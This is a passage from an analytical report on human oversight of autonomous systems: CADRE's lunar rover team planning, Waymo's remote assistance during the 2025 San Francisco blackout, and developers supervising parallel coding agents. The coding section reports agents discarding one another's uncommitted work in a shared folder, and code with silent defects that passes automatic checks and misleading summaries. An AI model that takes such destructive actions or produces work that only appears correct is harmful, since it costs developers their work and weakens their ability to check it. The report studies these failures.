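In CADRE, one agent plans for the whole team, whereas the vehicles in OPS-USERS divided their tasks by auction. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) also considers letting every agent calculate the whole team's plan from shared information, as satellites in NASA's Starling mission do. That works in orbit, where radio links are fairly predictable, but on the Moon, rocks and disturbed soil may block messages. Agents with different information could then make conflicting plans, which engineers would find hard to diagnose. A single leader with old information may make a worse plan, but the team still has only one plan to follow.

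Any of the four agents can lead, and they repeat the choice every ten seconds:

1. The agents run an algorithm that links them into a tree and identifies one of them as the appointer.
2. The appointer asks the others how close they are to their heat and power limits.
3. It names the agent with the most margin as leader and informs the rest. The role moves only after a large change in the margins, because otherwise it might keep switching between two similar agents.

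The election software also regularly picks a backup, the "designated survivor", to hold a copy of the leader's information. Every ten seconds, all agents send the leader and the backup the information needed for planning. This information is lost only if both fail before a new pair can take over.

### From a region to a drive

Controllers send the team a task network, which is a list of possible tasks with rules about their order and the conditions they need. Each task has an expected duration and effects, such as how much battery a drive will use. The leader's planner checks its plan once a second. It replans when it detects a conflict, a task fails, or the team reaches a milestone such as the end of an exploration drive.

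To replan, the planner first removes every task it has not yet handed to an agent. It then reads the team's current state and goes through the list in order of priority, scheduling each task as close as possible to its preferred time and leaving out any that would break a limit. Five seconds before a task is due to start, the planner hands it to the agent that will carry it out.

The planner cannot add a task that isn't in the network, so controllers may be surprised by when or where a rover drives, but not by the kind of task it performs.

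For exploration, the leader divides the unknown ground into as many areas as there are rovers. Each rover then picks its own destinations along the edge of its mapped ground. From time to time, the leader merges the rovers' maps and redraws the areas. In the conference talk *Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration (CADRE)*, Rossi and de la Croix (2024) expect that having the leader choose every destination would be more efficient, but would need more messages and make it harder for people to understand why a rover was crossing back and forth. JPL accepted some inefficiency partly to make the rovers' behaviour easier to interpret, which should help anyone who has to check it from a map.

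For formation driving, the leader gives each rover a corridor with times attached. If all the rovers stay inside their corridors, the distances between them are guaranteed to stay within the tolerance that controllers set. If one can't, they must all stop while the leader plans new corridors.

### Heat, power and a half-hour clock

A timer on a separate chip, outside the planner's control, shuts down all the agents at 25 and 55 minutes past the hour, and they restart on the hour and half-hour. The planner has to stop the drives and save its data before each shutdown. This is the kind of limit Foster recommends, because no mistake in the plan can keep a rover running through its cooling period.

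Engineers also set a minimum battery charge, for example 20%, and a maximum processor temperature of 65°C. Around noon, a rover can drive for only a few minutes before its processor gets that hot. Near dawn and dusk, heat is no problem, but the solar panels deliver less power.

The planner assumes that temperature rises at a steady rate. In simulations it rose steeply for about two minutes and then levelled off. Suppose, for illustration, that a processor starts at 45°C and has a limit of 65°C. The planner expects driving to add 4°C a minute, so it schedules a five-minute drive. If the temperature has reached 59°C after two minutes, replanning from that reading leaves only another minute and a half of driving. The rover might have managed three more minutes, because the heating was about to slow. Rabideau and colleagues found that a more accurate model would help little compared with replanning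 more often.

This fits poorly with a consent rule. A person who approved the five-minute drive would have approved a forecast that the designers knew was rough and that the planner would replace two minutes later.

Each agent also has its own controller software, which uses the agent's sensors to check the limits before and during every task. The controller can delay or stop a task, whatever the leader has planned. A plan based on old information may therefore waste time, but it should not overheat a rover.

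### When the leader or a link fails

Rabideau and colleagues say that if the leader fails, the team is idle for at most ten seconds before a new leader starts planning. The whole handover could take longer, because the agents first drop the tasks they have not started and wait for running tasks to end. The new leader begins only once every participating agent has confirmed it is ready, so no rover is still following the old leader's plan.

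A slow link does less harm during exploration than in formation. An exploring rover can carry on in its own area, and if an instruction arrives late, the rover's controller checks whether the task is still feasible. In formation, a rover that fails must report to the leader, which then tells the others to stop. The stop message contains only a task number, so that it is more likely to get through on a poor link. Until it arrives, the other rovers may keep driving out of formation, a limitation that Rabideau and colleagues acknowledge.

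The design assumes that every agent can always reach the leader, if only slowly. If a link can lose every message, two agents can never be certain that they have agreed on anything, because the last confirmation may not have arrived. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. CADRE is therefore better prepared for a rover to fail than for the team to split into two groups that can't communicate. The assumption may be reasonable for rovers that work within tens of metres of one another, but it would be a poor one for the caves in the Subterranean Challenge.

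### What controllers decide and what they see

For exploration, controllers send the boundary of the region. For formation driving, they send a destination, the distances between rovers and the largest acceptable deviation. Crescenta Valley Weekly's *CADRE Mini Robot Teams Head to the Moon* says scientists will still choose the areas to explore.

The controllers also decide which rovers take part, so in effect the planner needs their consent to drop a rover from a formation. If a rover breaks down during exploration, the other two can keep driving. In formation driving, the planner uses two rovers only if the controllers have marked the third as not participating. It will not leave out a rover that is merely unready. A rover with a broken wheel could therefore hold up the formation until somebody on Earth excluded it. This seems right, since a formation with one radar fewer collects different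 data, and scientists should decide whether those data are worth having.

JPL's technical accounts describe what controllers can command in much more detail than what they will see. The agents save logs before each shutdown, the base station can pass on the merged map, and JPL has mounted a camera on the lander. But the accounts don't describe the controllers' display or specify how often it will update, whether it will show why the leader replanned, or how many people will watch the team.

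### Testing the planner before flight

Rabideau and colleagues tested the software in five settings:

| Setting | What it tested | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Batch planning | Single schedules from given starting conditions | Carrying out the plan |
| Simple simulation | Planning and execution, with tasks that could run late or fail | The full flight software and real driving |
| "Dragonfarm", a set of rover computers joined by cable | The full flight software | Driving |
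| Development models | Driving outdoors, including at night | Temperature and battery-charge sensors, and the fourth agent |
| Flight models | The actual rovers and base station | Driving outdoors |

In the simple simulation, they made each type of task go wrong in every way they considered relevant. A drive, for instance, could start late, run late, end early or fail. Including the normal cases, there were 22 combinations of task and behaviour, and they checked how both the leader's planner and the agent's controller responded.

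These tests exposed "multiple bugs" in which a task definition led to undesirable behaviour. Rabideau and colleagues don't say how many there were or how serious they were. In slides from a later talk with the same title, Rabideau, Russino and colleagues (2025) conclude that exhaustively exploring how a plan might unfold can uncover such bugs.

The 22 combinations cover only one deviation at a time, so they are not exhaustive in that sense. If two types of task in the same experiment can go wrong together, there are 86 more combinations, even without counting which rover each task belongs to. The more realistic tests probably covered some of these by chance.

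Outdoors, the development models explored areas from 6 by 6 metres to 22 by 13 metres and drove in formation to goals 6 to 20 metres away. They also changed leaders during the experiments and stopped together when one rover could not follow its corridor.

The flight rovers had to stay in a cleanroom. *Maintaining Reliability in a Harsh Environment* (Shelton, 2025) describes a "Super Test" there on 22 December 2023 with all three rovers and the base station. Rossi and de la Croix report that the flight rovers completed a formation drive with the base station as leader. When rovers left the formation, the robots replanned and continued, completing three planning cycles in all. In two other experiments, the robots stopped when one rover's battery ran too low and replanned around an obstacle missing from their map. Operators started the software and did not intervene.

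In longer tests, the rovers stood still and cycled between waking and sleeping for more than nine hours. The planner shortened tasks as limits approached and responded correctly to sudden drops in battery charge and jumps in temperature.

This is a thorough programme for a small technology demonstration, but no setting combined rough ground with the full set of sensors and all four agents. The models that drove among rocks could not measure their own temperature or battery charge, and the models with those sensors stayed in the cleanroom. JPL also tested flight hardware, including one rover, in a hot vacuum chamber, but did not test the full team there.

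The long tests also cover little of the mission, since nine hours contain 18 cycles and 14 days contain 672. Even if all 18 went perfectly, the planner's true failure rate could be as high as about 15% of cycles, at the usual 95% confidence level. The other tests make such a high rate unlikely, but outsiders can't tell how unlikely without counts of runs and failures.

### Approving a planner instead of its plans

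CADRE's controllers approve a region, whereas the supervisor in OPS-USERS approved every new task list. Engineers had already approved CADRE's planner, its task network and its limits, so most of the oversight takes place before the mission.

A person could approve every team plan, since a signal takes less than three seconds to reach the Moon and return. But approval would use up working time. If approving each of the three plans in the cleanroom drive had taken two minutes, the rovers would have spent six minutes waiting, about a quarter of a 25-minute waking period. JPL also wants to use the method in more distant places, for which Rossi and de la Croix give round-trip signal times of between 4.5 minutes and more than four hours.

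Engineers can test a planner without time pressure on failures that a supervisor might meet once in her career, but not on problems they haven't thought of. MARBLE's supervisor, for example, could drive a robot through fog that blocked its planner. CADRE's controllers would have to notice such a problem before they could respond by sending a new region or excluding a rover.

The approval also applies only to what JPL tested. Rabideau, Russino and colleagues report in *Multi-Robot Cooperative Autonomy on the Moon* that controllers supply the task network and the regions of interest. Moving a boundary by a few metres probably changes little, but a new task or a different order of priorities could bring back the kind of bug that the simulations found. Someone should rerun those simulations before sending such a change.

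Shelton advises teams to write down which risks they have accepted so that they can refer to the record as members come and go. IM-3 will launch more than three years after the Super Test, and the operators may not be the people who chose the limits.

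## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

CADRE's controllers will approve a region and leave the rovers to plan their own drives. Robotaxi companies give their cars similar freedom on city streets, but a car can send a question to a person in an operations centre when its software is uncertain what to do. This system, which the companies call remote assistance, lets Alphabet's Waymo run about 3,000 cars with a few dozen assistants on duty at a time. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco made many of those cars request help at once, and the staff could not keep up.

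### From question to answer

A robotaxi plans its own route and movements, and remote staff advise it but do not steer it. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their systems work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because those dispatchers follow a flight throughout, while Waymo's staff do not watch the cars.

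According to Waymo's reply to the senator, a request goes like this:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a question. It may do so even if it could proceed confidently.
2. Software passes the question to a free assistant who has qualified for that type of request. The types range from checking whether a car is empty to suggesting a path around an obstacle.
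3. The assistant answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors show, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one video that Waymo published, a car delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter its path.
5. The assistant returns to the pool and takes the next question, from whichever car sends it.

Waymo says its remote staff answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

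Motional says its car stops safely and sends a remote assistant a question along with its proposed plan. The assistant can look through the car's outside cameras and approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility says its staff approve or suggest choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. In effect, changes beyond the plan limits require human consent.

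Waymo's remote assistants have a narrower job than the supervisors in the earlier cases. They don't set goals or follow particular cars, and they learn of a problem only when a car asks for help. They don't normally drive the cars either. Tesla lets its remote staff drive at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says it has used the tool only in training.

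All seven companies say that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, casts doubt on this. It cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected. But it often asks for help because it can't interpret a scene reliably, which also makes it harder for the car to recognize a wrong answer.

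### When no answer comes

Waymo says that if one of its cars loses its connection, the car can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars make a similar controlled stop.

Even when the connection works, all the staff may be busy. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) says that a car that asks for confirmation at a traffic light without power waits until an assistant has handled the request. This seems to conflict with Waymo's statement to the senator that cars settle most questions by themselves, but both can be true if lights without power are an exception.

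A rule for lost connections therefore may not help when staff are overloaded, because the car is still connected and keeps waiting in the road. Under Aurora's broader rule, a truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if an assistant does not respond "for whatever reason". Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it tracks how busy its staff are in real time and can reduce the number of available cars, bring in more staff or move requests to another centre. Both companies' measures would work whatever caused the overload, although neither company has published results from a comparable emergency.

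### About 43 cars per assistant

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant on duty. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

The ratio counts every car in the fleet, including those parked or charging. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If a moving car averages 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 are on the road on average, or about 23 per assistant. The 70 assistants also include the team that deals with collisions and the police, and not everyone may answer every type of question. For a difficult request, the number of moving cars per qualified assistant could be much higher.

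More importantly, the ratio doesn't measure how often cars ask for help or how long each answer takes. If each request took 20 seconds of an assistant's time, 70 people could answer every moving car once every 11 minutes and still be busy only 70% of the time. The website Human Progress takes the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for help, which may be true but doesn't follow from the ratio.

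Waymo records how often its cars request remote help, by city and time of day, but treats the figures as trade secrets. It says only that the rate per mile has fallen. According to Markey's office, all seven companies refused to give their rates. Motional did disclose that stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its requests in 2022 and about 6% more recently, but these shares don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

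Waymo reports a median one-way connection delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Markey's office treats this difference as a serious risk and cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That threshold has little relevance to a stationary car waiting for an answer, for which the time until somebody is free matters far more. A two-minute wait is 480 times as long as a 250-millisecond delay.

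The figures for Waymo's staff numbers, fleet size, response times and connection delays all come from Waymo itself. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and, according to Waymo, confirmed that it followed industry best practice. Waymo's description of the audit mentions training, daily operations and cybersecurity, but not whether the staff could handle a sudden rise in requests.

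### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday. Waymo's filing gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights have already failed. Cars treat them as four-way stops, without notable problems. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
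| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down. |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up efforts to park cars or call them back. |
| Next day | Service resumes, except in small areas still without power. |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed intersections without working traffic lights more than 7,000 times that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first, a precaution left over from when the service was new and the fleet smaller. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars asked more often as the blackout continued into the evening. Waymo's filing does not explain why the trouble began around five o'clock. The sun set at about that time, which may have made unlit signals harder to recognise.

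*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025), published by Bloomberg the day after the outage, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have lost their connection. Waymo, however, attributes the delays to the number of requests.

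Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stop the car could not end without outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's page *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, which averaged about two per car.

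Waymo says that congestion and other drivers, rather than traffic lights, caused some of these stops. Even if all of them had involved traffic lights, they would equal less than a quarter of the crossings, so most crossings probably went smoothly. But many cars still stopped in the road, for at least two minutes each, or at least 53 hours in total.

In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. These figures don't measure how long the stops lasted, and Waymo declined to tell a city hearing on 2 March 2026 how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

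The evidence about emergency services comes from the city. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two cars that first responders had to move, and declines to speculate about the responders' wider experience. According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters found routes blocked on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars was also shown at the hearing.

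Emergency staff have a hotline for such cases, but the surge slowed it too, which made it a much less useful backup. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called it 31 times and that one caller waited 53 minutes on hold.

### Why staffing for the average fails

Suppose 400 robotaxis in one city share ten assistants, and each question takes 30 seconds to answer. On an ordinary day, each car stops to ask a question once every 30 minutes of driving on average. The assistants are then busy about two-thirds of the time, and under a queueing model with several assistants, a car waits less than two seconds for one on average.

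This staffing also leaves ample room for random variation in the number of questions. The cars send about 133 questions in ten minutes, typically varying by about 12, and the assistants can answer 200. As long as the questions are unrelated, the staff will almost never fall behind for a full ten minutes.

Now the power fails, and every car asks for confirmation after five minutes of driving. At first the cars send 80 questions a minute, but the assistants can answer only 20. Waiting cars send no new questions, so the queue eventually stops growing. Each answer lets a car drive for another five minutes, so once the queue is stable, 100 cars are moving at any time and the other 300 are standing still.

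| | Ordinary day | Power cut, 400 cars | Power cut, 200 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants busy | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Average stop per question | about 30 seconds | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Cars stopped | 7 | 300 | 100 |
| Cars moving | 393 | 100 | 100 |

In the last column, half the fleet could leave without reducing the number of cars in motion, because the extra 200 cars would only be blocking the road. This supports Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, who told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

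The suspension would also have to come quickly. In the example, about 190 cars have stopped after five minutes and 260 after ten. Waymo took about 55 minutes from the surge to the suspension, although the real surge probably built up more slowly than in the example. A company also can't withdraw its cars instantly, because they may have to cross more intersections without working lights to reach a depot, and they need somewhere to park. Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back in waves.

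Hiring enough people for the surge would be expensive. The company would need 52 assistants to keep them busy less than 70% of the time during the power cut, but on an ordinary day they would be busy only 13% of the time. According to Human Progress, China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and has since loosened the rule. At that ratio, the company in the example would have 133 people on duty, who could handle the surge but would normally be busy only 5% of the time.

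A worldwide pool of assistants such as Waymo's is a cheaper reserve, because during a power cut in one city, assistants who cover other cities are still free to help. The pool helps only if those assistants are qualified to answer the question and their own cities have few requests. Even with this pool, Waymo had a backlog of requests in December.

The example also leaves out traffic. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law school centre. A car may receive its answer and still be unable to move because the car ahead is waiting for its own. The assistants would then need to answer the front car first, which is difficult if each of them sees one car at a time and the software treats every request as independent.

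### One answer for many cars

Many of the cars were, in effect, asking about the same power cut. Waymo has since added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason the lights are off so that they ask less often. In the example, ten assistants could keep up at 70% utilisation if each car asked after 28 minutes of driving instead of five, which would cut requests per hour of driving by more than 80%. A single human decision to mark the region could achieve this.

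This seems the right fix for power cuts, but it removes some human checks. The confirmations presumably caught an occasional mistake, but Waymo has not published how often an assistant told a car to wait. A wrong mark would also affect every car in the region, rather than only the one car that receives an assistant's wrong answer.

Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden increases in questions about failed traffic lights so that it can respond sooner. At the hearing, it mentioned more training for hotline staff and a way to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to give its ratio of staff to cars or say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

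The two new tools in Waymo's filing are specific to traffic lights. An earthquake or a flood could lead thousands of cars to request help with a different problem at the same time. Zoox's approach of reducing the fleet when staff are busy and Aurora's rule of pulling over when nobody answers are more general. Waymo may have similar undisclosed measures, since it regards its fallback procedures as confidential.

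### What regulators require and can check

As of March 2026, the United States had no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate autonomous vehicle companies' practices.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where driverless cars may use public roads. The CPUC then reviews a passenger safety plan, which must explain, among other things, how passengers can reach the company and get a timely answer. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the plan's required contents, which do not include a ratio of staff to cars or a maximum time for staff to answer a car's request for help.

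That document approved Waymo's expansion to more of California on 14 August 2026. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the December power cut. CPUC staff ruled the objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road. But the DMV had approved the expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the power cut, so it could not have considered what happened then. The CPUC did ask Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams, changes to operations and messages to riders. The approval does not commit Waymo to any specific number of assistants.

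Waymo had told the CPUC in January that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address. The evidence from the hearing makes this hard to accept. Regulators could require a company to show, in a simulation or a drill, what its fleet does when every car in a city asks for help within a few minutes. They would not have to set a ratio of remote staff to cars, which would soon be out of date as the cars improve.

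The companies keep detailed records that would help with such a test. Waymo says it logs every exchange between an assistant and a car, Aurora links each recorded session to a named user, and May Mobility records its assistants' screens. Outsiders see little of this. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to tell a CPUC conference on 9 January how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the number of stops three weeks later but reserved the right to keep such figures confidential in future. If the regulator had the time of each request and each answer, it could work out how long the cars waited and whether more staff, fewer cars or fewer questions would have helped most.

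## Developers who run several coding agents at once

Coding agents edit files, run commands and test their own work. A developer who runs several of them decides what each one should do, answers its questions and judges whether its code is correct. This is a broader job than that of a remote assistant at Waymo, who answers a car's question and moves on to the next car. By 2026, researchers had shown that a good display helps developers keep track of several agents, but there was much less evidence that it helps them recognise bad code.

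### From one session to several

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from June 2026 with 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran several agents in parallel. By their own estimates, they did 45% of their coding with several sessions at once, 49% with a single session and 6% without AI. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions. Each person's maximum was between three and eight sessions at once, although one also described handing small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. Half of the participants were PhD interns and all were enthusiasts, so these figures probably overstate what an ordinary developer does.

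Most developers began running several agents to fill the time they spent waiting for one. An agent may take several minutes over a task, so the developer starts a second, and then a third. One participant said that with five or six sessions there was almost always a question to answer or an agent to redirect, so the idle time had disappeared.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer opens each session herself and gives it a task. In another, a lead agent splits a job into tasks, assigns them to other agents, and revises the task list as results arrive. If a test fails, for example, the lead agent may add a repair task and postpone everything that depends on it. The developer has approved only the job, much as CADRE's controllers approve a region, and she may never look at the current list.

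### What the agents rely on

In a software project, the shared plan consists of a task list, the dependencies between tasks, and rules for which agent may edit which files. Developers often write down only part of this plan.

Suppose a developer has two agents working on an online shop. Agent A rewrites the function that calculates the price of an order, while agent B builds the invoice page. The developer tells both that the function returns the price in cents, so a $50 order gives 5000, which B's page divides by 100. Halfway through, A decides that dollars would be simpler and makes the function return 50. It updates its own tests, and they pass. B's tests also pass, because they use a made-up price of 5000. The agents never edited the same file, so the version control software merges their work without a warning. The invoice page then divides 50 by 100, and the shop sends an invoice for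 50 cents.

B relied on a detail that A changed, even though A changed only how it carried out its own task, which would normally count as a tactical change. Giving each agent its own worktree, a separate working copy of the project's files, would not have helped, because worktrees stop agents from overwriting one another's files but also hide A's change from B until the merge. A test that creates an order and reads the resulting invoice would have caught the mistake, as would a rule that A must ask before it changes what a function returns.

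Developers describe similar problems. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said that an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later, and decide differently elsewhere. One of Long and colleagues' participants found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after the other would have.

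### One engineer and 64 agents

One developer can use coding agents to rewrite a large program. In May 2026, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he ran about 50 workflows over 11 days to translate 535,496 lines of code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, and he used one of its models before release, so few developers could have matched his resources.

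Each workflow was a loop in which one agent did a task from a list, at least two others looked for faults in the result, and an agent applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

The agents' plan consisted mainly of two documents. One explained how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and the other listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner spent about three hours discussing the translation guide with Claude, had agents review both documents, and read over them himself. After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448.

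About two minutes later, the agents were undoing one another's work. One agent ran a command that sets aside all unsaved changes in a folder, and another ran the command that brings them back. Then an agent ran a command that discards unsaved changes. Each command can make sense for a programmer working alone, but these agents shared a folder.

A separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner had Claude add a workflow instruction that banned these commands and told agents to save only specific files. He divided the work among four worktrees with 16 agents in each. This solved the immediate problem, but it depended on all 64 agents following the instruction. Blocking the commands outside the agents, as Foster recommends for important limits, would have been safer.

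At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines a minute. Reading the million or so lines that the port added would take 420 to 830 hours at that rate, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. Sumner instead read the workflows' outputs to look for problems. When he found one, he had Claude change the loop that produced the faulty code so that it wouldn't repeat the fault.

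He could work this way partly because Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions (individual checks) that worked for either version. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated the code in about two days, but nothing compiled. Fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours, and getting the tests to pass came after that.

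Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since a release on 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a software developer, checked his own copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it contained the new version. This is good evidence that the port works in everyday use, though rare faults may take longer to appear. A port is unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. A developer who asks for a new feature has no such standard unless she writes one.

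### Before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, twelve of them from Microsoft. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and found four kinds of oversight:

| Stage | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Before giving a task | Set permissions and standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete | They still felt they had little control over how the agent worked |
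| Planning with the agent | Drafted and revised a plan, and split the work into small tasks | They could not tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
| During the run | Glanced at the log, if they looked at all | Correcting an agent in the middle of a task was unreliable |
| Afterwards | Read the changes, ran tests and asked for fixes | Unfamiliar code took longer to understand, and each fix needed another review |

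Few developers watched agents work, probably because the tasks they assigned were small and finished quickly. That may have changed since 2025, as developers now leave agents running for hours. Watching also helps less if the developer can't correct the problems she sees. One participant found that an agent given new information mid-task did not get back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

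Some participants read every line before accepting it, especially in large existing systems. Others treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

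Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of code. That seems fair, but in the online shop example, the shortcuts can all fail at once. The function still returns cents in the developer's plan, both agents' tests pass, and both agents' summaries may look normal.

The developers in Long and colleagues' interviews had the added problem of dividing their attention. Their five practices, which the researchers call PILOT, were:

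- Planning: they split work into manageable tasks and prepared the information each agent needed.
- Isolating: 11 of the 14 divided code and tasks so that agents would not edit the same things. Two others gave each agent a whole project, and one accepted conflicts and sorted them out later.
- Logging: seven kept text files of decisions and results, which both they and later sessions could read.
- Observing: ten arranged their windows so that they could see every session at a glance.
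- Triaging: they looked for signs that an agent had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unusually long, and decided which one to deal with first.

Questions and errors needed attention soonest, but participants missed these signals most consistently. They would return to a session and find it had been waiting for an answer.

### A dashboard for several agents

Long and colleagues built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, around these practices. Before work starts, it looks for tasks that would edit the same file or need another task's result, and suggests which tasks can run together. It records each session at three levels of detail, from a short summary to the full log. A dashboard shows which agents are running, which have finished and which need an answer. The developer can click through to each agent's window.

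The researchers tested the tool in August with 16 developers at their company, most of whom had little experience of running agents in parallel. Each developer spent 20 minutes on one small project with the tool and 20 minutes on another without it. The researchers varied the order and which project went with the tool. Each project had six tickets, or short work requests. Two required changes to the same file, a third depended on a fourth, and the last two were independent. Without the tool, participants could still use GitHub's Copilot agent, open several sessions, create worktrees and take notes.

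| Measure (ratings from 1 to 7) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| People who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
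| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The number of tickets per minute rose by 63%, and the peak number of agents people ran at once rose by about one. The small increases in the last two rows were not statistically significant.

The gain in speed is probably real for work of this kind, since each person used both setups. Its cause is less clear, because the study tested planning, logging and the dashboard only as a package. The tool also came with a five-minute video that taught the five practices, so some of the gain may be due to training. But six of the eight people who used the tool first said they applied what they had learned when they worked without it, which would make the gap look smaller.

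More importantly, a ticket could count as completed even if its code was wrong. The researchers checked that the code contained the changes participants had reported, but they didn't require participants to review the code, and they didn't measure how well participants could find mistakes. A subtle error like the one in the invoice could therefore have passed as completed work.

The results on control are less certain than the results on speed. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a real improvement in control of about one point on the seven-point scale, but an improvement as large as the 2.56-point gain in noticing when agents needed help is unlikely. The ratings measured how successful people felt, and the researchers did not test whether people's interventions improved the code.

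Participants' comments suggest why knowing more about the agents' progress did not make them feel more in control. Two said that switching between sessions to check on the agents normally helped them remember what each one was doing. They switched less with the dashboard, which one described as "giving up my internal representation". Another became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely.

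Seeing which agents are running, waiting or finished is separate from judging whether their code does what it is supposed to do. The most direct evidence for this comes from asking 16 participants which setup made the agents' output easier to verify. Nine saw no difference, four chose the tool, and three chose working without it. Yet they rated the dashboard's usefulness for its main purpose at 6.88 out of 7. Long and colleagues recommend that such tools let developers move quickly from an agent's status to the code and the evidence they need to judge it.

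### Confident and wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people judge an agent's code. The 36 participants worked with one agent on one short task at a time, so they had no other sessions to keep track of.

Each participant did six Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. For another, it wrote code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail. For the third, it wrote code that passed the checks but had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

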